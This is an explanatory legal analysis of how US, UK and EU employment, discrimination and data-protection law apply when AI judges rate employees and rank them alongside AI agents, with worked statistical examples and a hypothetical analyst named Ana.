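Congress wrote the test for disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, sets out the test's three steps in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), but it wants courts to read them narrowly.

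The employee must identify a particular practice and show that it causes the disparate impact. An imbalance in the workforce is not enough. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court refused to infer discrimination merely because an Alaskan salmon cannery had mostly white staff in some jobs and mostly nonwhite staff in others. If an employer combines an AI score with attendance and a manager's opinion, the employee normally has to show that the AI score caused the disparity. But Title VII lets the employee challenge the whole process if its parts cannot be separated.

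**Business necessity.** The employer must then show that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men and is lawful only if it meets this standard. An employer could probably justify rewarding copywriters for polished prose but would struggle to justify rewarding repair technicians for it.

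Employers often defend a hiring test by showing that people who score well on it later get good performance ratings. That defense is weaker when an AI judge produces the ratings. If the hiring test and the judge both favor fluent writing, their scores will agree even if neither measures how well people do the job. The employer would need a separate measure of job performance, such as error rates or expert grades.

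Even if the employer proves business necessity, the employee can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, which is an equally effective practice that would cause less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. Such a practice may be easier to find with an AI judge than with a manager, because the employer can rerun the judge on last year's reports with different instructions. An instruction to weigh style can lead a judge to penalize prose by non-native speakers, so deleting "professional writing" from the scoring guide might reduce the disparity at almost no cost.

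The employer can't add points to the scores of the disadvantaged group, because the 1991 law forbids adjusting test scores by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Discarding the results is also risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. An employer faces less legal risk if it corrects how the AI judge scores everyone before any promotion depends on the scores.

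### Testing promotion rates

The usual measure of disparity is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = one group's rate of favorable outcomes / the rate of the most favored group

Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies have generally seen evidence of adverse impact when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four agencies adopted in 1978 and which cover promotion as well as hiring. It is a rule of thumb, and under the Guidelines, agencies should also consider statistical significance and group size.

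Imagine a department of 30 people that promotes everyone whose average AI rating exceeds 4 out of 5.

| Group | Employees | Promoted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Asian | 10 | 3 | 30% |

The impact ratio is 30% / 50%, or 0.6, well below four-fifths. But under Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, chance alone would produce a split at least this unlikely about 44% of the time. Courts usually look for a figure below about 5%. If just one of the 13 promotions had gone to an Asian employee instead of a white one, the rates would have been 40% and 45%, and the ratio would have risen to 0.89.

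The result depends heavily on the number of employees. In a company ten times the size with the same promotion rates, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 1,000 times. The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. If a company promotes 1,000 of 2,000 white employees and 450 of 1,000 Asian employees, the ratio is 0.9, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time.

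A team of 30 is too small for a nonsignificant result to show that the judge is fair. An employer that uses the same judge in many departments can compare people within each department and then combine the results, so that differences between departments don't distort the total.

### When AI agents raise the bar

Ranking people against AI agents can increase the disparity between groups of people even if nobody's score changes. Suppose one group's ratings average 3.6 and another's average 3.5, and both sets of ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. If everyone above 3.6 gets a bonus, 50% of the first group and 42% of the second qualify, so the impact ratio is 0.84.

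The employer then adds its agents to the ranking. They take so many of the top places that a person now needs a rating of 4.2 to get a bonus. Only 11.5% of the first group and 8.1% of the second qualify, so the ratio falls to 0.70.

The agents don't count as a group in this calculation, because the law compares people with people. But an employee could challenge the joint ranking as the practice that caused the disparity, and ranking people separately from the agents is an obvious alternative. Whether it would be equally effective depends on the purpose of the ranking. It would work just as well for dividing a bonus pool among employees, but perhaps not for deciding which tasks to automate.

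### Federal enforcement since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies, in Executive Order 14281, to stop using the theory as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment discrimination laws, warned employers in 2023 guidance that they could be liable for the disparate impact of AI hiring tools. It has since removed that guidance from its website, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*.

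In September 2025, the EEOC gave its field offices two weeks to close every investigation that rested on disparate impact alone. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency sent right-to-sue letters to the people who had filed those charges, which let them go to court themselves. In October 2025, one of them sued the EEOC for closing her case. The agency has also cut many of its statisticians and labor economists, whose skills matter in cases about software. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, the agency's only Democratic appointee, objected to the new enforcement plan partly because AI employment tools can contain "inherent biases".

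On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact under Title VII was unconstitutional. The office argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race, and it cites *Ricci* as an example. On its reading, disparate impact is only a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. An employer would only need to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and employees would have a heavier burden to prove causation and offer an alternative.

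This reading would defeat most claims about AI judges, because a judge's preference for fluent prose usually comes from its training rather than the employer's intent, and a rating system nearly always serves some business purpose. In *Griggs*, however, the Supreme Court held that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. Even the office accepts that refusing a free and equally effective fix for a known disparity can support an inference of intent, so an employer that did this could still be liable.

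The opinion doesn't bind the courts, and employers can still lose disparate-impact cases under Title VII, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. The opinion also doesn't address age discrimination.

The EEOC may soon stop officially recognizing the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House, for review, a proposal to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines. Ogletree Deakins notes that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Rescinding the guidelines would not change Title VII, and courts could still consider impact ratios and significance tests as evidence.

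That evidence may become harder to find. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes that the EEOC has also proposed to end employers' reports on the race and sex of their workforce, which can help either side in a lawsuit.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important American lawsuit over AI and employment concerns hiring only. Derek Mobley alleges that screening tools from Workday, the HR software company, unlawfully rejected his applications for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers using its software, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). ("Agent" here has its legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf.)

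In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let applicants aged 40 or over join a nationwide collective action alleging age discrimination by Workday. *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that she found Mobley had met the low bar for this early stage of the case by alleging a unified policy of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined.

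The court made several further rulings in 2026:

- Judge Lin held that job applicants, and not only existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive reports. She later refused to let Workday appeal that point before the case ends, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).
- In May, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it.
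- In June, Judge Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also allowed a disability claim alleging that the software can infer poor health from signs such as medical leave. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, add that under California law Workday would answer directly for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable.

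The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants on race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions, that each customer configures the tools differently, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. Workday also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

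Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### How a case about ratings would differ

Some of the obstacles in *Mobley* would matter less to an employee challenging a performance rating. An employer normally knows its employees' ages and can check who received an AI score, whereas Bot Mutiny reports that the data the *Mobley* plaintiffs obtained don't include age. The employee can also sue the employer directly, without showing that a software vendor was its agent. The dispute over whether applicants can bring disparate-impact claims based on age wouldn't arise either, because the Supreme Court case that recognized such claims, *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), was about the pay of existing employees.

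But a low score alone may not be enough for a discrimination claim. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), an intentional discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that an employee must show some harm to the terms or conditions of her job, but that the harm need not be serious. An employee would be wise to connect the rating to a lost raise, promotion or assignment. If managers can override the AI's scores, the employer may argue, as Workday does, that people caused the outcome. The employee could respond with records showing that managers rarely changed the scores.

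Numbers would often be the greatest difficulty. *Mobley* potentially involves millions of applicants, but an employee's department might have only 30 people.

### Illinois and California

State law may matter more than federal law for AI ratings. Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 1, 2026, makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against employees on a protected basis. The statute covers promotion, discipline, discharge, selection for training and the terms of employment, so an AI rating that affects any of these can be covered. It also bans using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class and requires employers to notify employees when they use AI for these decisions.

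HB 3773 refers to the effect of the AI, so an employee doesn't need to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. Its AI provision doesn't set out a business-necessity defense or a numerical threshold such as the four-fifths rule, so courts will have to decide whether a small disparity from a useful rating tool is unlawful.

California's Civil Rights Council has regulated automated-decision systems in employment since October 1, 2025. Its rules cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, including an AI rating that a manager consults before deciding on a promotion. The rules treat evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant to a claim or defense. A court can consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it found, and how the employer responded.

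An employer in California therefore has a reason to test its AI judge and act on the results. If it tests through lawyers, as Workday did, it may be able to keep the results private, but it generally can't rely on them in its defense while withholding them from the other side.

California also requires more from employers than the Office of Legal Counsel would. A practice with an adverse impact must be necessary to the safe and efficient operation of the business, and it can still be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would work equally well. Discrimination based on English proficiency also needs a business justification. Judge Lin's June ruling might help employees in other states. If a California company runs the rating software from its headquarters, an employee in Ohio could try to sue the company under California law, although the ruling came early in the case and was about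 job applicants.

### Indirect discrimination in the UK and EU

Under section 19 of the UK's Equality Act, a "provision, criterion or practice" that an employer applies to everyone is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group and the claimant at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Race includes nationality and ethnic or national origins. The Act has no four-fifths rule. A tribunal considers less discriminatory alternatives when it decides whether the practice was proportionate.

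The closest British precedent for challenging an AI rating is *Essop v. Home Office* (2017). The Home Office, a government department, required staff to pass a skills test before promotion. The pass rate for ethnic minority candidates was 40.3% of the rate for white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain the disparity. An employee in Britain challenging an AI judge's ratings could therefore rely on a clear gap between groups without proving which style feature produced it. The employer could still defeat an individual claim by showing that the person scored poorly for an unrelated reason, such as not doing the work.

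EU directives use a similar test and require the employer's means to be "appropriate and necessary". In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Danish employer that paid supplements based on qualities such as flexibility. Employees couldn't tell how it had calculated the supplements, and men's average pay was 6.85% higher than women's. The court held that when a pay system is this opaque, and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate. An employer that sets raises using AI scores it can't explain could face the same burden.

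European law can protect some employees outside the disadvantaged group. In *CHEZ* (2015), a shopkeeper in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town challenged the practice of placing electricity meters too high to read. She wasn't Roma, but the Court of Justice held that she could claim because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbors. Section 19A of the Equality Act has allowed similar claims in Britain since 2024. If an AI judge rates polished prose higher and this disadvantages employees of a particular national origin, a British-born colleague who writes just as plainly may be able to sue too. Such claims could protect some people who write unaided, but only where a protected group is also disadvantaged.

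### Disability and the pace of AI agents

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), an employee can sometimes bring a claim without comparing groups, even in a team too small for a significance test. The ADA forbids standards that screen out, or tend to screen out, an individual with a disability unless the standards are job related and consistent with business necessity. It also requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation, meaning a change that lets a qualified person do the job, unless the change would cause the employer undue hardship.

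The hardest cases may involve output. Suppose Ana's employer sees an AI agent write 40 market reports a week and raises the target for its human analysts from 4 to 10. An analyst who uses dictation software because of a hand injury can write only 5.

US law gives employers a good deal of freedom to set such targets. The EEOC's interpretive guidance on the ADA uses the example of an employer that requires typists to type 75 words per minute. The employer doesn't have to explain why 65 wouldn't be enough, but it must show that it imposes the requirement in practice. If most of Ana's colleagues write 6 reports and keep their jobs, the employer can't credibly treat 10 as a requirement for her alone.

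If the other analysts do reach 10 because they use an AI writing tool, the employer needn't lower the target, but it may have to help the injured analyst meet it, for example by supplying a version of the tool that works by voice. An employer that normally bans chatbots might also have to make an exception for someone with dyslexia. If the AI judge marks down reports labeled as AI-assisted, the employer should make sure the accommodation doesn't lower that person's rating.

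EEOC guidance from 2002 describes a company that dismisses anyone whose annual sales fall more than 25% below the median. Under this rule, it dismisses a salesperson who had taken five months of medical leave as an accommodation. The EEOC considered it unlawful to dismiss her without adjusting her figures for the time she was away.

Adding AI agents to the median could make such a rule much harsher. If five salespeople close 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 sales, the median is 100 and anyone below 75 loses their job, so everyone keeps theirs. Adding four agents with 300 sales each raises the median to 120 and the cutoff to 90. The person with 80 sales then loses their job without having sold any less. If a disability explains that person's lower sales, the employer would have to defend both the rule and its decision to count the agents.

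British law can go further by requiring an employer to adjust the target itself, if that is a reasonable way to remove a disabled employee's disadvantage. Section 15 of the Equality Act also covers unfavorable treatment because of something arising from a disability, such as slower work, when the employer knows or should know about the disability. The employee does not have to show that another worker, human or AI, was treated better, and the employer must show that its treatment was proportionate.

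In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of a Deaf Indigenous employee of the software company Intuit who had sought a promotion. The complaint alleged that she had to take an automated video interview without the human captioning she had requested, and that the feedback after her rejection advised her to practice "active listening". Intuit and the interview company, HireVue, denied the allegations, and HireVue said that Intuit had not used its AI assessment.

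## Legal duties when software evaluates employees

Suppose a company has an AI judge rank its market analysts and AI agents by the quality of their reports. Ana, one of the analysts, comes last. Her manager looks at the ranking but not at her reports, and the company dismisses her. Discrimination law compares groups of people, so it may not help Ana if the judge underrates everyone who writes without AI. Other laws apply whenever software rates employees, whichever group they belong to.

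What the employer owed Ana depends heavily on where she works. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Duty | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her that software rates her | Yes | Yes | In some states |
| Consult before acting | Works council, if there is one | Yes, for a redundancy | Usually only with a union |
| Show her the scores | Yes, her own | Yes, her own | Mainly in California |
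| Provide human review | Yes | Yes, if software alone decided | Some states, from January 2027 |
| Explain the decision | Yes | Yes | Some states, from January 2027 |
| Have a fair reason for dismissal | Yes, after six months in firms with more than ten employees | Yes, after two years (six months from January 2027) | Usually no |

### The AI Act's rules for rating systems

Much of the German column comes from EU law, and the EU's AI Act will add to it. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI intended to evaluate workers' performance, to allocate tasks based on their behavior or traits, or to make decisions about promotion and termination. The system that ranked Ana fits this description, but a system that scored only AI agents would not, because the category concerns people.

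The Act exempts some systems that perform minor tasks, but never one that profiles people. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace* notes that profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's work performance. One of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system is a law firm's software that scores associates on billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness to email, then uses the score to allocate clients' work. Another is a platform that automatically suspends tutors whose score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks and later deactivates their accounts. The Commission treats this as termination because the tutors can no longer work there. A tool that only gives employees feedback on voluntary training is not high-risk.

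The Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, here Ana's employer:

- The provider must manage risks, examine its data for certain biases, document the system, state how accurate it is and design it so that people can oversee it.
- The employer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also inform employees and their representatives before using the system at work.

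An employer can have both sets of duties. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. A company that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank its staff could therefore become responsible for testing and documenting it.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Most of the standards are still late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

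Some employers will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a vendor first sells a rating system in the EU before December 2, 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The exemption covers later sales of the same system, so an employer could buy it in 2029 and still be exempt. Vendors often replace the language model inside a product, and the regulation doesn't settle whether that counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

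Even when the duties apply, complying with them may not reveal a skew in ratings between people and AI agents. Providers must look for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause discrimination that EU law prohibits. A lawyer could argue that underrating human work threatens the right to protection against unjustified dismissal, but nobody has tested that argument in court. The accuracy duty is more promising, since a system that underrates people is inaccurate. But a provider could report one overall accuracy figure, because the Act calls for separate figures, where appropriate, only for "persons or groups of persons", which does not include AI agents.

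The 2026 amendment also lets employers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, but it doesn't require them to look for those biases. To compare people with AI agents, an employer needs only a record of who or what did the work, not sensitive data.

### Notice and consultation

Ana already has rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Her employer must tell her what it uses her data for and whether software alone makes significant decisions about her. Before it bases such decisions on systematic automated evaluation, it must also assess the risks to the people it evaluates and, where appropriate, ask them or their representatives for their views.

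German law goes further by giving the works council, which employees elect to represent them, a right of codetermination over technology that can monitor behavior or performance. The employer can't introduce Ana's ranking system without the council's agreement or a decision by a conciliation committee. Any general appraisal criteria also need the council's agreement, and the council can call in an expert at the employer's expense when it needs to assess AI.

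These powers apply even when no protected characteristic is involved. A works council could refuse to agree until the employer showed how the AI judge scores human and AI-made reports of equal quality. Codetermination is therefore one of the few existing rules that could reveal the skew before anyone loses a job because of it. However, many German workplaces have no works council, and where one exists, it would have to think to ask for this comparison.

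Elsewhere in the EU, employee representatives often have a right to be consulted but no veto. The consultation requirement can still delay a system. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, France, ordered a company to suspend AI tools it had begun to pilot before its works council had finished considering them.

In *K GmbH* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that agreements between employers and works councils on processing employees' data must meet the GDPR's general requirements, and that courts can review them fully. The case concerned a German company's agreement on moving employees' data into Workday's software.

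### What Ana can see

After the dismissal, Ana can ask for a copy of her personal data, and her employer normally has a month to reply. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them were personal data. By the same reasoning, Ana should get the AI judge's scores for her reports and any written comments on them.

Ana probably can't get the AI agents' scores, because information about software is not personal data. Her colleagues' scores are their personal data, so the employer may withhold those to protect the colleagues' privacy. Ana could learn that the judge gave her report 3.1 out of 5 without learning that it gave a weaker report by an agent 3.9, and she needs both figures to show a skew. A court might order the employer to disclose the agents' scores, but only after she sued.

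### When a ranking counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, as a dismissal clearly does. The employer can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the employee, a law authorizes it, or the employee explicitly consents. Dismissing an employee by software is hardly necessary for the contract, and regulators doubt that employees can freely consent when they might lose their job for refusing.

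Ana's employer would reply that her manager made the decision. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar defense in *SCHUFA* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored her. The agency argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had decided. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the borrower would lose protection whenever two companies split the work, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

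If Ana's manager dismissed her because she ranked last, the ranking probably counts as a solely automated decision. That would be less certain if the manager had weighed the ranking against her sales record and her clients' opinions.

Even where the GDPR allows an automated decision under a contract or with consent, the employee has the right to obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the result. These rights help Ana whether the error came from her sex, her accent or her plain prose. But they cover only her own case and don't give her a comparison of how the judge treats people and agents.

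### An explanation she can use

The GDPR also gives Ana a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the customer's rights.

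For Ana, the equivalent of the formula would be the judge's prompt and scoring guide, but these don't explain why a language model gave her 3.1. The model's written comments may not explain it either, since an author label can change an AI judge's choice even when its comments give other reasons. The employer could explain the score better by changing her report, scoring it again and showing her the result. If the same analysis rose from 3.1 to 3.8 after a chatbot rewrote the prose, Ana would have strong evidence that her prose had lowered her score.

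Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output, so the employer couldn't avoid it by having a manager sign the letter. The article has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify rating systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027, so it is doubtful that Ana could use it now.

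### Grounds for dismissal in Germany

The EU has no general law on when a dismissal is fair. In Germany, employees with more than six months' service in a firm with more than ten employees can challenge a dismissal, usually within three weeks. If there is a works council, the employer must hear its views before dismissing anyone, or the dismissal is void.

The employer can't dismiss Ana for poor performance just because she ranks last, since someone always does. The Federal Labor Court has treated output that stays more than a third below the average of comparable employees for a long period as a sign that an employee isn't doing what she can. Suppose Ana writes 4 reports a week and each of her four colleagues writes 5. The average is 4.8, so she is 17% below it. If the employer also counted an agent that writes 40, the average would be 10.7 and Ana would be 63% below it. Because an agent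 isn't an employee, the relevant figure is 17%.

The employer could instead argue that AI agents have replaced the job. German courts rarely question that business decision, but the employer must then choose whom to dismiss mainly by length of service, age, dependants and severe disability. It can keep certain key performers out of the selection, so a rating might still matter, but it can't simply dismiss whoever scored lowest.

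### Platform workers and the proposed Quality Jobs Act

Ana would have clearer rights if she delivered meals through an app. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people whose work a digital platform organizes, including the self-employed. A platform must disclose the main parameters of its automated decisions and the relative importance of each. A human must make any decision to suspend or terminate an account, and the platform must give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply.

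A freelance analyst who competed with AI agents on a platform could use the disclosure rule to ask how the platform ranked the analyst against the agents. The directive also requires platforms to assess, at least every two years and with workers' representatives, how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment. It doesn't require them to test whether those decisions favor AI-made work.

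Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. The Commission urged them that day to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company.

The Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act that could extend some of these protections to ordinary employees. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) wrote on November 30, in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, that Commission vice-president Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December. Parliament and the member states would still have to agree before it became law.

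Aloisi and De Stefano argue that existing law leaves gaps. An employer can comply with the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets, and the AI Act doesn't cover management software outside its definition of AI. They want independent human review, risk assessments throughout a system's use and a duty to suspend harmful systems. They also want unions to bargain over a system's design, since employees who hear about it shortly before it is installed have little influence. A risk assessment could address Ana's problem if it covered fairness to individuals as well as equality between groups.

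### Britain: capability or redundancy

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rule on automated decisions. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an employer can generally let software alone make a significant decision about an employee, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The employer must tell the employee about the decision, let her respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. A decision counts as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it.

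Unfair dismissal law gives Ana stronger protection. In most cases she currently needs two years' service to bring a claim, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts this to six months from January 1, 2027. The employer must show a potentially fair reason for dismissing her, such as capability or redundancy, and must have acted reasonably in treating that reason as sufficient for dismissal.

To dismiss Ana for capability, her employer must honestly believe, on reasonable grounds, that she couldn't do her job well enough. Under a code of practice from Acas, the public conciliation service, the employer should tell her about the problem, hold a meeting, normally give her a chance to improve and allow an appeal. If the employer unreasonably ignores the code, a tribunal can raise her compensation by up to 25%. Ranking below an AI agent is weak evidence that she can't do her job, since the agent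 might outrank every competent person in the company. Ana could cite the experiments showing that AI judges favor AI-made work, but most of those experiments tested hiring, peer review or writing tasks. Blind expert grades of her own reports would be more persuasive.

Redundancy, by contrast, applies when a business needs fewer employees for a particular kind of work, and an AI agent is not an employee. If agents take over half of the market reports, the company can have a genuine redundancy even if all its analysts are excellent. It must still consult the analysts, choose fairly among them and consider other jobs for those it selects. If it proposes at least 20 redundancies at one establishment within 90 days, it must also consult employee representatives.

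Ranking people together with AI agents can distort an employer's choice among the people. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good, and each wins half of their comparisons with other people but only a third of those with agents, because the software judging them favors AI. If 80% of Ana's comparisons are with agents and only 20% of Ben's are, she wins 37% overall and he wins 47%. An employer that uses win rates to decide whom to dismiss would dismiss Ana before Ben because the software compared her with agents more often. A Bradley-Terry model would correct for this if the bias were equally strong in every comparison with an agent.

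British tribunals may not examine the scores closely enough to notice. In *British Aerospace v Green* (1995), the Court of Appeal held that an employer needs a fair selection system that it applies fairly, and that tribunals shouldn't normally re-mark the employees. In *Haycocks v ADP* (2024), a recruiter came last in his team's scoring and received his scores only after he was dismissed. The court upheld a finding that the dismissal was fair, partly because he could challenge the scores in a proper appeal. Ana would do better to challenge the system, for example by showing that nobody had checked whether it could rate human work accurately.

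### The United States

Most American employers wouldn't have to give Ana a reason, a warning or an appeal unless her contract or a union agreement required it. State and local laws provide some of the missing protections.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-known law on auditing employment software. An employer that relies heavily on an automated tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and give people ten business days' notice before using the tool to assess them. The law covers only hiring and promotion, so it doesn't apply to dismissals.

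It also wouldn't expose the skew if she had applied for a promotion, because the audit compares impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. Suppose a fair judge would put 60% of men and 60% of women above the promotion threshold, and a preference for AI-made work cuts both figures to 30%. The impact ratio is 1.0 before and after, so the tool would pass its audit. Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

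Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state delayed it, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, is due to start on January 1, 2027. It drops the duty of care and the required impact assessments, which would have focused on protected groups. It requires employers to give notice when they use covered software in important employment decisions. After an adverse decision, the employer must explain the software's role and give the person a chance to correct personal data and, where commercially reasonable, obtain human review. These explanations could help someone like Ana, whose complaint doesn't involve race or sex, although each explanation covers only one case.

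California's privacy regulations impose similar duties on larger businesses from the same date. They cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions on matters such as pay, promotion and dismissal. The business must give notice before using the software, explain on request how the software reached a result, and let the employee either opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Illinois's discrimination law already requires notice when AI is used in such decisions.

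State legislators have also proposed laws on automated management. California's SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have banned employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting to its broad notice requirements. Its sponsor introduced a new version, SB 947, in 2026.

The federal government has tried to restrain state AI laws. A budget bill included a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that criticized Colorado's law, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. In April 2026, the department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's original law, shortly before the state replaced that law. An executive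 order can't repeal a state law, so employers still have to comply with state laws unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

### A reviewer who sees only the score

Many of these protections depend on human review. If Ana's manager knows only that she scored 3.1 and came last, the manager has no basis for disagreeing, and so approves the rating with all of the AI judge's bias intact.

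Courts and regulators have begun to examine whether human review of automated decisions is more than a formality. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's claim that staff had meaningfully reviewed decisions to deactivate drivers suspected of fraud, finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include ride-hailing software that sets drivers' pay under formal human oversight, where appeals rarely change the outcome.

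California's regulations give the most practical test. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Ana's manager may have had the authority but did not analyze the output along with other relevant information. If an employer relied mainly on software to dismiss someone, SB 7 would have required a reviewer to gather other evidence, such as the employee's actual work and supervisors' evaluations.

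If an employer's managers overturn only 1% of the judge's ratings, that doesn't prove the ratings are accurate, because managers who never open the reports would overturn just as few, or fewer. Logs showing that managers opened the reports and spent time on them would be better evidence.

A manager who sees the AI's score of 3.1 before reading Ana's report may look for reasons to justify it. Having the reviewer grade the report before seeing the score would be safer, though none of these laws specifically requires that. The reviewer should also grade some of the agents' reports without knowing their source, because someone who reads only Ana's work might notice that 3.1 is too low, but not that the agents' scores are too high.

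Even a careful reviewer may miss a small skew in a single case. Two competent people can easily differ by 0.3 points on one report, so if an AI judge took 0.3 points off all human work, each deduction would look like ordinary disagreement. The employer could detect the pattern only by comparing many human and AI-made reports, and rights to individual review do not require it to do so.

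## How to audit an AI evaluator for a human-AI skew

A standard demographic audit, such as the one New York City requires for some hiring and promotion tools, compares people only with each other, so an AI evaluator that underrates all of them relative to AI workers can still pass.

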